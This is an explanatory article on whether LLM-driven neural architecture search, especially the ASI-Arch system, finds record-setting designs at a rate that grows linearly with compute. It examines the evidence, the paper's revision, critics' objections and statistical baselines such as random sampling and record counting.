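# Scaling laws for automated discovery: does LLM-driven architecture search grow linearly with compute?

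## What is a scaling law for discovery?

A scaling law for discovery is a formula that relates what an automated search finds to the effort put into it. The finds may be mathematical identities, equations that fit a set of measurements, or designs for neural networks. Effort usually means computing power or the number of candidates tried. In *A Vision for Auto Research with LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) conjectured that if AI systems took over the steps of research, their output might follow power laws of its own, and people who knew those laws could divide their computing budgets better. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that ASI-Arch, a system in which language models design and test new language-model architectures, accumulated record-setting designs at a nearly constant rate as it ran more experiments. Forecasters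 care about this linear relationship because it would let them convert a computing budget directly into an amount of research progress, without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

### Neural scaling laws

The name comes from an older result about training. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, and its success is usually measured by the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of the computing power, or compute, used in training. The exponent is about −0.050, so doubling the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.97, and ten times the compute multiplies it by about 0.89. Some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude.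 *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence more to that range than to the size of the exponents, because the range lets researchers use small models to predict how a large one will turn out. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes this use, in which a laboratory forecasts the loss of a large run before committing the compute to it.

The curve must eventually flatten because a loss cannot drop below zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is compute (or model size, or data), L∞ is the floor and α is the exponent. Plotting L(C) − L∞ against C on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line with slope −α. The slope can change from one experimental regime to another, so the paper treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

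A discovery-scaling law uses the same method but changes both axes. The vertical axis shows either the number of finds or the score of the best find so far, instead of the loss. The horizontal axis shows search effort, which researchers measure in different units. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts the proposals that a language model generates. Xu and colleagues plot finds against experiments and report the total compute in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one graphics processor, the chip that does most AI computation. These units are interchangeable only while every candidate takes about the same amount of compute to write and test.

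Another difference is that a cumulative count of finds cannot go down, because it comes from a single search and each find stays counted. Kaplan and colleagues compared many separately trained models, any of which could have done worse than a smaller one. Since a cumulative line is bound to rise as finds are made, only whether it bends is informative.

### From menus to code

An architecture is the arrangement of layers and operations in a neural network, as distinct from the parameters that training sets. For most of the field's history, people designed architectures by hand. Neural architecture search is the attempt to automate this work, and its early versions chose from a set of options that people had defined in advance.

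Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, searched for networks that classify small images by sliding small windows, called filters, across them. For each layer, a second network, the controller, picked a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a filter width from the same four numbers, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That makes 64 combinations per layer and about 10^27 for a 15-layer network, before counting optional extra connections between layers. The software then built and trained each chosen network and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. It used that accuracy as a reward, adjusting the controller's parameters to make choices that had led to accurate networks more probable. After 12,800 networks, the best design, once refined and fully trained, reached a test error of 3.65%, slightly better than the previous best model of a similar kind.

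The search used a lot of compute, training 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says it took two weeks, which comes to about 270,000 GPU-hours, while an earlier survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days, or twice as much. Even if the surveys agreed, the GPU-hours would not be directly comparable with those of a search from 2025, because newer chips do more work in an hour.

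Later methods use less compute. Some train one oversized network once and score candidates as parts of it, while others keep a population of designs and mutate the better ones. But Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that all these methods still search a space that people designed by hand and must rebuild for each new task. Language models loosen that limit. They have learned from a good deal of the research literature and can write a new architecture directly as code, so the space of designs they can reach is practically unlimited.

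*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) notes that hand-built search spaces guarantee designs that run, whereas language models struggle to produce complex, valid architectures reliably and tend towards a narrow set of patterns from their training data. An LLM-driven search may therefore explore only one region of an unbounded space. This matters for scaling because the search could exhaust that region.

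### One turn of a discovery loop

A discovery loop is a system that repeatedly proposes a candidate, tests it, records the result and uses the record to make its next proposal. One example is ASI-Arch, which searches for linear attention designs. Most language models relate the words of a text to one another through ordinary attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention, as formulated in *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020), replaces those comparisons with a running memory of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. As the memory fills, its entries begin to interfere with one another. One remedy is DeltaNet, which, according to *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026), first computes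 what the memory already returns for the current token and then writes only the difference. ASI-Arch uses DeltaNet as its baseline, the existing design that a candidate must beat.

At the start of each turn, the software draws one design from the ten best on record as the parent, and four more from ranks 11 to 50 as further examples. It adds notes from a library covering about 100 papers on linear attention, chosen to match the weaknesses identified in the last analysis. The software gives all of this to the proposer model, the language model that writes the candidates, and instructs it to read the existing code, save a complete working replacement for the DeltaNet layer and explain the reason for the change. The replacement must keep the layer's inputs and outputs the same and its complexity below quadratic.

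The system runs two checks on each candidate before training it. The first is for novelty: the system finds the five most similar explanations in its history, and a language model judges whether the new idea differs in more than wording. The second is for soundness: automatic tests and another model look for faults in the code, such as a layer that lets the network use later words when predicting earlier ones. The system sends back any candidate that fails, with comments.

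Then the system trains the candidate as a small model of 20 million parameters on a billion tokens of text. If the program crashes, a debugging model uses the error log to repair the code and tries again. A monitor stops any run that trains at less than half the baseline's speed or whose loss is suspiciously low, which is usually a sign that the answer is leaking into the network's input. The system then scores the trained model by combining its loss, its results on standard tests and a language model's rating of the design. Another model compares the results with those of the parent and closely related designs, records which changes seem to have helped, and saves the analysis for later turns. Promising candidates also go through verification, a retest at a larger model size or under stricter conditions.

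AgentNAS, the system that Jeong and colleagues built, uses a different loop. A planning model proposes up to eight architectures at a time and reads a leaderboard between rounds. This phase ends when the planner chooses to stop, after 160 evaluations, or after 64 successful evaluations without an improvement. These rules are a sensible way to save money, but a record that ends at the first long plateau provides little evidence about the shape of the curve beyond it.

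### Two quantities from the same search

The discovery count is the cumulative number of candidates that pass a stated test. The best-so-far score is the best score any candidate has reached by a given point in the search. Both are calculated from the same list of results, but they can follow quite different curves.

Suppose a baseline scores 50 and six candidates score, in order, 51, 48, 54, 52, 53 and 52. If every candidate that beats the baseline counts as a discovery, the running count is 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while the best score so far is 51, 51, 54, 54, 54, 54. The count keeps rising after the third candidate, although the best score stops improving. The hit rate, the share of candidates that pass the test, is five in six and sets the slope of the count. As long as the hit rate holds, the count grows linearly, whether or not the best score improves. The count also depends on the test used.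 If each discovery had to beat the best design so far, the same six candidates would yield two discoveries.

The ASI-Arch claim concerns the number of discoveries. Jeong and colleagues tracked the best score instead and found that language models reached strong architectures quickly but soon stopped improving on them. A conventional search that started from those architectures often improved on them further. It reduced the error from 45.08% to 38.71% on an image task called Spherical, but brought no improvement on two of the 17 tasks. The best score may therefore plateau because of the search method, even when better designs can still be found.

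### The candidate curves

Here, t is the number of units of effort and N is the number of discoveries. Most curves that researchers fit or might fit to such data belong to five families.

- Linear growth is N = a·t. Each unit of effort yields the same number of finds.
- A power law is N = a·t^b. With b = 1 it is the straight line again, and with b below 1 each further unit yields less than the one before.
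- Logarithmic growth is N = a + c·ln t. Each doubling of effort adds a fixed number of finds, so each new find costs a fixed percentage more than the last.
- The stretched exponential, in its usual form for growth towards a ceiling M, is N = M·(1 − e^(−(t/τ)^β)), where τ sets the time scale and β, between 0 and 1, stretches out the approach.
- A saturating form starts like a power law and then bends. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, uses N = a·t^k/(1 + μ·t^k), which levels off at a/μ.

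The table gives one example of each. The constants are invented, and chosen so that every curve gives about 10 finds after one unit of effort. The last two columns show how much doubling the effort adds early and late in the search.

| Curve | Example | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 | Gain from t = 1 to 2 | Gain from t = 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10·t | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | +10 | +1,000 |
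| Power law, b = 0.5 | 10·t^0.5 | 10 | 32 | 100 | +4 | +41 |
| Logarithmic | 10 + 10·ln t | 10 | 33 | 56 | +7 | +7 |
| Stretched exponential, β = 0.5 | 100·(1 − e^(−0.105·t^0.5)) | 10 | 28 | 65 | +4 | +12 |
| Saturating, k = 1 | 100·t/(9 + t) | 10 | 53 | 92 | +8 | +4 |

Under linear growth, doubling the effort doubles the total at any stage. Under the power law, it multiplies the total by 2^b, here about 1.41, also at any stage, so doubling the finds takes four times the effort. Under logarithmic growth, each doubling adds seven finds, whether it takes one extra unit of effort at the start or a hundred later on. For the two curves with a ceiling, the effect of a doubling depends on how far the search has already gone. The saturating curve is especially misleading because its first doubling adds almost as many finds as the straight line's, but a late doubling adds almost none.

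The same formulas apply to the best-so-far score if N is the improvement over the baseline. A single search may well need two formulas, such as a linear one for the count and a logarithmic one for the best score.

The phrase "straight line" also causes some confusion. In work on neural scaling laws, it usually means a straight line on logarithmic axes, where every power law is straight and only the slope distinguishes b = 1 from b = 0.5. The ASI-Arch claim is about ordinary axes, where a straight line means that returns do not diminish. That is a much stronger claim, and a straight line on logarithmic axes does not establish it.

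Telling the curves apart takes a long run. At ten units of effort, the power law, the logarithm and the stretched exponential in the table reach 32, 33 and 28, close enough that chance could explain the differences. At a hundred units, they reach 100, 56 and 65. Rovai ran into this problem with an equation-search program that uses no language model. Across 213 short runs, Rovai compared four curves by a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. The stretched exponential scored best in 49% of the runs, the straight line in 22%, the power law in 16% and a log-normal curve in 13%. Under a second criterion, which penalises extra constants more heavily, the straight line's share rose to 28% and the stretched exponential's fell to 41% on the same data.

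## What did the ASI-Arch experiment find?

Xu and colleagues first published ASI-Arch on 24 July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They reported 106 state-of-the-art architectures from 1,773 trials and about 20,000 GPU-hours, and called the linear relationship between architectures found and computing hours the "first empirical scaling law" for scientific discovery. On 8 October 2026 they replaced the paper with a revision under its current, plainer title. The revision covers the same search but counts 105 architectures, plots them against the number of experiments instead of computing hours, and calls the growth "near-linear".

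### Researcher, Engineer and Analyzer

Xu and colleagues divide the discovery loop among three modules. The Researcher writes designs, the Engineer trains and tests them, and the Analyzer interprets the results. The original search used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both wrote designs, since using the two together gave more variety. In addition, o3 checked code and analysed results, while GPT-4.1 repaired crashes and caught repeated ideas.

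The search began with a good deal of human knowledge, in the form of a library of linear-attention research. Xu, Mi and colleagues, from the same group, built a more general version of the system. In *ASI-Evolve* (2026), they report that the library had roughly 150 short entries. After every trial, the software retrieves the three entries closest to the result and stores them with it for use in any later turn that builds on that design. Xu and colleagues traced 51.7% of all the designs to this library, 38.2% to the system's own earlier results and 10.1% to neither.

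Among the 105 successes, the share that came from earlier results was 44.8%, compared with 37.7% among the other candidates. The ASI-Arch team takes this as a sign that the system learns from experience, but the evidence is weak. If each design counts once, 47 successes came from earlier results, and the lower rate would have given about 40. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

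Each turn draws its parent and examples from a pool of the 50 top designs. The software updates this pool only periodically, because several search processes run in parallel and all need a stable list. The pool stayed fixed for the first 200 trials, which Xu and colleagues call the cold start, and was then refreshed whenever 50 new results had come in. So during the first 11% of the run, a good new result could not become the parent of a later design.

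The novelty check compares explanations, so two designs that work in much the same way can both pass if they are described differently. Each of the 105 rows in the revised list counts as a discovery, although the list has only 100 distinct names and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that designs sharing a name are similar.

### The fitness score

A single number, the fitness, decides which designs enter the pool:

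fitness = ⅓ · [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmarks) + J]

The two Δ terms measure how far a candidate improves on DeltaNet in training loss and in average benchmark score. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues scaled it to separate candidates within about 10% of the baseline. J comes from a language model that rates each design from 1 to 10 for complexity, efficiency and innovation. DeltaNet's rating is fixed at 5, and the rating of Gated DeltaNet, a later design that adds control over how quickly the memory fades, is fixed at 10. The software then rescales each rating s to (s − 1)/9.

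With a sigmoid centred on the baseline, a candidate that equals DeltaNet scores 0.5 for loss, 0.5 for benchmarks and 0.44 from the judge, which average to a fitness of 0.48. A better loss or better benchmark results can each add at most 0.5 to the total before averaging, while raising the judge's rating from 5 to 10 adds 0.56. The judge's rating can therefore raise a design's fitness slightly more than either measured term.

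The judge's influence also grows during the search. As candidates improve, they reach the flat upper part of the sigmoid, where further improvements in loss or benchmark results hardly change the score. Xu, Mi and colleagues say they intended measured results to guide the early search and the judge's more subjective preferences to count for more later. They add that 78% of the strong designs from the second half of the run build on designs from before round 900.

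The software also discards any candidate whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network has access to the answers. This precaution is sensible, but it would also have discarded a real improvement of that size.

### From 1,773 trials to 106 designs

In each of the 1,773 trials, the software tested a 20-million-parameter model on ten benchmarks with up to 500 questions each. This stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or five to six per trial. In the first version, 1,350 candidates passed. The group then retrained about 400 designs at 340 million parameters, which took about 10,000 more GPU-hours, or about 25 per design. Of these designs, 106 were labeled "state of the art".

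On those figures, 76% of trials passed the first stage, the group retrained about 30% of the designs that passed, and about 27% of the retrained designs succeeded. The 76% is doubtful because Xu, Mi and colleagues give 1,350 as the number of candidates the system *generated* in 1,773 rounds. If they are right, 1,350 is not a count of the designs that beat the baseline.

The retraining stage is a less demanding test than its size suggests. Like the small models, the larger models were trained on only a billion tokens, which gave them about three tokens per parameter instead of 50. A design could therefore pass by learning quickly at the start of training, even if it would later lose its lead.

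Here "state of the art" meant that a design had beaten a chosen baseline at 340 million parameters after this short training, rather than the usual meaning of the best known result on a task. Xu, Mi and colleagues name DeltaNet as that baseline, and every design in the revised list also beats Gated DeltaNet on both loss and average test score. A new design did not have to beat any of the designs ASI-Arch had already found.

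The baselines are also no longer the newest human designs. In the same month as the revision, Liu, An and colleagues started their own search from a newer one, Gated DeltaNet-2, which splits erasing from writing in the memory (*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). The list of discoveries does not compare any of the 105 architectures with Gated DeltaNet-2.

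### How large were the gains?

At 340 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet averages 42.10 on seven tests. The 105 designs beat it by 0.27 to 2.48 points, with a median of 1.44, and their losses are 0.2% to 2.2% lower. These are modest improvements that a good paper by human researchers in this field might report.

Results from the small models only roughly predicted those from the larger ones. HyenaMAFR, the design with the highest test score at 20 million parameters, led Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 after retraining at the larger size, which is below the median. The best design after retraining, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, had led by only 0.43 points as a small model. Sampling error accounts for part of this mismatch. With 500 questions per test and accuracies near 36%, the standard error on a seven-test average is about 0.8 points. Comparisons are somewhat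 more precise if all the models answer the same questions, but DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet are only 0.37 points apart at 20 million parameters.

The loss figures also need care, because DeltaNet's loss at 20 million parameters is 4.5749 in the list of discoveries but 4.3861 in the revision's separate comparison with another search program, which used the same amount of text. That difference is about as large as the discoveries' gains over DeltaNet, and about 60 of the 100 discoveries with a listed small-model loss would not beat the lower figure. Different settings probably explain the discrepancy, and the original comparison is still fair if DeltaNet and the candidates were trained under the same conditions.

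The list also gives AdaptiveTokenRouter and HybridFlowNet identical losses, to four decimal places, at both model sizes, yet their test scores at 340 million parameters differ by 1.69 points. This may be a copying error. If they are one design under two names, the noise in the test scores is much larger than the gains the scores are meant to establish.

The strongest evidence comes from five finalists. Xu, Mi and colleagues chose them to represent different design ideas, so they are not simply the highest-ranked designs. In the first version, the group trained them at 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, and later at 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives the later results. The search used the development tests but did not use the held-out tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better.

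| Design at 1.3 billion parameters | Development tests | Held-out tests | All tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
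| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

FusionGatedFIRNet's average test score is 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet's. Mamba2, a well-known human design, beats DeltaNet by 0.34 points, which is the source of the claim that the best discovery gained nearly three times as much. The five finalists gained 0.56 points on average, but AdaMultiPathGateNet gained only 0.07, less than Mamba2. All five have lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than any of the human designs, although HierGateNet's is lower by only 0.01. The perplexity results are better evidence than the test averages, which a single test can change substantially. For example, Gated DeltaNet averages 0.58 points below the older DeltaNet, and one set of yes-or-no questions accounts for 0.47 points of that gap.

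Two of the finalists appear under the same names in the list of 105, so their results on the same seven tests can be compared across model sizes. FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet falls from 2.86 points at 340 million parameters to 1.44 at 1.3 billion, and ContentSharpRouter's falls from 2.26 to 0.68. The larger models also trained on about 15 times as much text, so either the extra size or the extra training could have narrowed the gaps.

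The amount of training is also somewhat uncertain. Xu, Mi and colleagues state that these models trained on 100 billion tokens, while the revision gives 15 billion for the same results. The lower figure fits the revision's settings, since 30,000 steps at about 524,000 tokens per step comes to 15.7 billion. The 100 billion figure may have come from the name of the data collection, sample-100BT.

The new designs are also slower and need more memory. On the group's own hardware, DeltaNet processes 5,063 tokens per second in training, while the five finalists process 3,426 to 4,168, which is 18% to 32% slower. They use 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11 for DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues gave every design the same amount of text, so the slower ones received more computing time. Liu, An and colleagues instead matched the compute, giving less text to designs that need more computation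 per token, and rejected any design that took 1.2 times as long per step as their baseline. None of the five finalists would pass that limit if DeltaNet were the baseline.

### What changed in the revision

| | First version, July 2025 | Revision, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials at 20 million parameters | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Designs retrained at 340 million | about 400 | about 150 |
| Designs called state of the art | 106 | 105 |
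| Share of retrained designs that succeeded | about 27% | about 70% |
| Horizontal axis of the main figure | computing hours | experiments |
| Description of the curve | "first empirical scaling law" | "near-linear" |

The missing design is almost certainly SpectralContextMixer. The first version lists it with a loss of 5.1512 at 20 million parameters, about 13% worse than DeltaNet. If only designs that beat the baseline could advance, as Xu, Mi and colleagues state, it should not have reached the retraining stage. The revised list has 105 rows in alphabetical order and omits SpectralContextMixer, which would fall between SparseTempGateNet and StatGateRouter. Xu, Mi and colleagues were already reporting 105 designs in March 2026, so they made the correction before the revision.

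Two borderline cases remain. BAMG_MemoryGate scores 0.06 points below DeltaNet at the small size, and ResiFuse-CausalGater ties with DeltaNet. They may still have met the condition, because the list averages scores from seven tests, while the search used ten.

A difference of one design hardly affects a count of this size. The drop from about 400 retrained designs to about 150 matters more, because the number of trials is the same and the number of successes is nearly the same. The lower figure would mean that most retrained designs passed, instead of most failing. A design could be counted as a discovery only if the group retrained it, so the number of discoveries partly depends on how many designs the group chose to retrain. If 1,350 candidates passed the first stage, between 950 and 1,200 of them were never retrained.

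Plotting discoveries against experiments instead of GPU-hours changes what the line measures. About half of the 20,000 GPU-hours went on retraining. If the search improved and sent twice as many designs to be retrained, with the same share succeeding, discoveries per experiment would double. But each retrained design uses about 25 additional GPU-hours, so discoveries per GPU-hour would rise by only a third. A plot against GPU-hours therefore shows only part of any change in search quality. A plot against experiments avoids this problem, but it no longer directly relates discoveries to compute.

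### How much does the straight line establish?

ASI-Arch averaged one discovery for every 17 experiments or, using the GPU-hours reported in the paper's first version, one for every 190 GPU-hours. These averages cover the whole run, so a curve that bends would give the same averages if it ended at the same point. Xu and colleagues give no slope or error bars for the line, and they do not test whether a power law or a saturating curve fits the same points as well.

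The ASI-Arch result has no error bars, but a rough calculation suggests that a single run with 105 discoveries cannot easily distinguish linear growth from a power law with an exponent of 0.8. With an exponent of 0.8, about 60 of the discoveries would fall in the first half of the run and 45 in the second. A search with a constant discovery rate would show a gap at least that large about one time in eight, even if each discovery were independent of the others. Discoveries in ASI-Arch are often variations on earlier ones, so they probably cluster, which makes the uncertainty larger. The exponent matters for forecasting because ten times as many experiments would yield 1,050 discoveries under linear growth but about 660 with an exponent of 0.8.

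The rule for choosing which candidates to retrain is also unclear. Xu, Mi and colleagues require a design to exceed the baseline "on both dimensions", which could mean loss and benchmarks, or measured results and the judge's rating. Either way, the group must have made some further selection to get from 1,350 candidates to 400 or 150, and it describes the chosen ones only as promising. The selection matters because, if the group retrained designs at a steady pace throughout the run and a steady share of them passed, the count would rise in a straight line even if the search never got better at finding good designs.

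The list of discoveries does not help settle the question, because it omits the round in which each one was made, so readers cannot rebuild the curve from it. A separate success rate for the 200 cold-start trials would have been especially useful, because the pool did not change during them. If the slope were the same before and after trial 200, that would suggest that updating the pool made little difference to the number of discoveries.

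### Two shorter reruns

The revision adds two runs of the whole loop, each with 120 results. Xu and colleagues changed the proposer model to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, dropped the cold start and refreshed the pool every 20 results. They tracked the best score so far, using the sum inside the fitness bracket before division by three. One run finished at 2.5161 and the other at 2.4311, a difference of 3.4%. They conclude that the trend is not an accident of a single run.

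The reruns support a narrower claim than linear growth in discoveries, because their published results track the quality of the best design and don't include the number of successful designs. The reruns were also too short to test whether that number grows linearly. At the original rate, 120 experiments would yield about seven discoveries, but could easily yield four or ten by chance.

The best score rose in steps, so a straight line would fit it poorly. In the first rerun it was 2.3518 after both 20 and 100 results, then rose to 2.5161 by the end. The score is also capped at 3 by construction, so it must eventually flatten however good the designs become, and the run was already within 0.65 of the cap after 20 results.

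Xu and colleagues also compare the area under each best-score curve, which differs between the two runs by only 0.45%. This is weak evidence that the runs progressed similarly, because the area depends almost entirely on the score a run reaches at the start, and later progress barely changes it. The areas are 281.3 and 280.1, and a run that scored 2.3518 on its first result and never improved would have an area of about 282.

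Another run replaced the human-made library with one that GPT-5.5 had compiled using OpenAI's literature-search tool. Its score reached 2.5500 after 80 results and stayed there, slightly above the first rerun's final score. The search therefore does not seem to need a library compiled by hand. Each library was used in only one run, so the difference in scores could easily be chance.

### How critics responded

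Early readers reacted as much to the tone as to the results. In the Hacker News thread *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Jimmc414 thought the paper could be very big if its claims proved reproducible. Another commenter, yorwba, replied that if the work were on the level of AlphaGo, other people would be making the comparison. The group has since dropped AlphaGo from the title, although the system's name still contains "ASI", the usual abbreviation for artificial superintelligence.

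The more technical objections in Jimmc414's thread were good, and later results partly answer them. The commenter supermdguy asked whether selecting on the same tests for thousands of rounds would make the system overfit, that is, find designs that suit those particular tests. Four of the five finalists beat DeltaNet on the six held-out tests, but the average gain is 0.29 points, compared with 0.77 on the development tests. Overfitting could explain the smaller gain, though the held-out tests may instead be less sensitive to architecture.

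BoiledCabbage asked whether the designs that win as small models also win as large ones. At 1.3 billion parameters, which is far smaller than commercial language models, all five finalists still beat DeltaNet overall, though one barely does. Their leads shrink where they can be compared across sizes, and the other 100 designs have no results at 1.3 billion parameters.

*A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, is the most direct criticism of the scaling law. Its author accepts that the engineering is real and useful but describes the law as "just a straight line on one graph", a local trend that is little evidence about scientific progress in general. Xu and colleagues conceded much of this when they dropped the word "law" in their revision, but they still conclude that they see "no saturation in sight". A single run of 1,773 experiments can support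 that conclusion only for the range it covered.

The same post questions the language-model judge, which might overrate a design that has an eloquent explanation. The author points out that the group had not shown how well the ratings were calibrated or whether different judges would agree. The fixed ratings for DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet partly anchor the scale, but they do not establish either of these things. The objection applies mainly to the direction of the search and the choice of designs to retrain, since the judge's opinion cannot lower a model's loss at 340 million parameters.

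Another criticism in the post is that the winning designs are inelegant, with gates and routing mechanisms stacked on top of one another. Xu and colleagues largely agree about what the designs contain. When they classified the components mentioned in each design, they found that the successful ones relied on gating and convolutions, both long-established techniques, and rarely used anything exotic. They regard this as a strength, because human researchers also tend to make progress by recombining methods that already work. However, a search confined to one region of the design space would likely produce the same pattern, and in such a search a steady rate of discovery might not last.

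Other researchers still cite the original claim. Liu, An and colleagues write in their review of earlier systems that ASI-Arch "reports that discoveries grow with compute", although the revision from the same month plots discoveries against experiments.

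## Would a search that learns nothing also give a straight line?

A search that learns nothing would also give a straight line, as long as the test for a discovery stays fixed. The discovery count rises linearly whenever the hit rate is constant, and a search that ignores its own results can have a constant hit rate. ASI-Arch's line could look much the same if its database and analysis of past experiments contributed nothing. The discoveries could still be real, because a model trained on the linear attention literature might propose an architecture that beats DeltaNet once in every 17 attempts, from the first trial to the last.

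### Independent trials with a fixed test

Suppose each trial succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. Each trial then adds p discoveries on average, so the expected number of discoveries after n trials is pn, a straight line with slope p. The actual count varies around that line with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)).

With 105 successes in 1,773 trials, p is about 5.9% and the standard deviation of the count is about 10. Most reruns of such a search would end with between 85 and 125 discoveries. In a run that ended on exactly 105, the largest gap between the count and the straight line would typically be about nine. That gap is small on a chart that goes up to 105, so independent trials would also produce growth that looks "near-linear".

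Researchers can run a search that learns nothing as a control. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares a discovery loop called ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling, which asks a language model for a program many times and keeps the best. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A second simple method, which shows the model a random choice of earlier programs that ran successfully, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a repeat might change some of these results. The comparison also uses each method's best result, which learning ought to improve most.

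A control can remove learning gradually. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes a design that divides a fixed budget of 200 candidates equally among runs that cannot see one another's results. One long run is ordinary evolution, 200 runs of one candidate each are pure sampling, and the cases in between allow a little learning.

Such a control must give both searches the same starting knowledge. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve a prompt full of expert hints about packing circles into a square, it reached the best earlier result in all three runs, compared with one of three when the prompt was minimal. ASI-Arch's library of research papers may similarly raise its hit rate from the first trial.

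### Counting only records

The count grows far more slowly if a candidate must beat every earlier one. Among n independent scores with no ties, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. *Extremes and Records* (2019) adds up these chances to get the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

In 1,773 independent trials, the expected number of records is about eight. Roughly six of them would come in the first 200 trials and only two in the other 1,573. The expected number would not reach 105 until about 10^45 trials. If a record must also beat the baseline, only the 105 successes can qualify, and the expected number for 1,773 trials drops to about five.

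*Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) points out that the mean and variance of the record count are the same for any score distribution, as long as the scores are independent. Here the standard deviation of the record count is about 2.5.

This makes the record count a useful check for learning, since a search that improves should set records faster than independent draws would. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies the same check to financial returns and finds that records among the positive returns arrived more than 2.5 standard deviations faster than expected if returns were independent.

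The shorter ASI-Arch reruns don't clearly pass this check. In the first, the best score after 100 results was the same as after 20. With independent draws, there is a 20% chance that the best of the first 100 scores falls among the first 20. The run with the AI-compiled library did not improve after result 80, which would happen two times in three with independent draws. The timing of improvements in both runs would therefore not be unusual for a search that learns nothing, but 120 results are too few to rule out learning.

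### How slowly the best score rises

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n candidates should score near the level that only one candidate in n exceeds. The chance of exceeding μ + zσ falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so setting n·e^(−z²/2) equal to 1 gives z ≈ √(2 ln n). This formula captures how the best score grows with n but somewhat overestimates its value. For 1,773 candidates it gives 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the exact expected value is about 3.4.

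| Candidates tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |

Doubling a search of 1,773 candidates would double the expected discovery count but raise the best score by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Raising it by one standard deviation would take about 60 times as many candidates. The best score would rise at a different rate under other score distributions, and faster if a few designs were extremely good.

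Some of the apparent rise also comes from random measurement error. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suspected that the winning ASI-Arch designs "just had good numbers due to random variation". This is a serious concern for the small models, whose seven-test average has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. If all 1,773 designs were equally good, the best would still appear about 2.7 points above the average design.

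The retest at 340 million parameters weakens the objection considerably. Xu and colleagues evaluated the larger models on the full test sets, which have about 1,200 to 10,000 questions each. That cuts the sampling error to roughly 0.4 points, and the median lead over Gated DeltaNet is 1.44 points. Scores would also vary somewhat between training runs of the same design, but chance alone is unlikely to explain most of the list.

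In another experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, luck did affect which candidates won. They searched for scaffolds, programs that chain several language-model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches chose winners after running each scaffold on the questions three times. The winners scored lower over ten further runs, and there was no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling. On the test questions, all the automatically chosen scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote among several answers.

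### Finds that repeat one another

Discoveries can also arrive at a steady rate while more and more of them repeat earlier kinds of design. Suppose there are K kinds of successful design and each find is equally likely to be any of them. The expected number of distinct kinds after n finds is K·(1 − (1 − 1/K)^n). With 100 kinds, 105 finds would cover about 65 of them, 41 in the first half of the run and 24 in the second, while the total number of finds would still rise in a straight line. Ecologists call the curve of distinct kinds a species-accumulation curve. In their surveys, new species become rarer over time even if specimens are collected at a constant rate.

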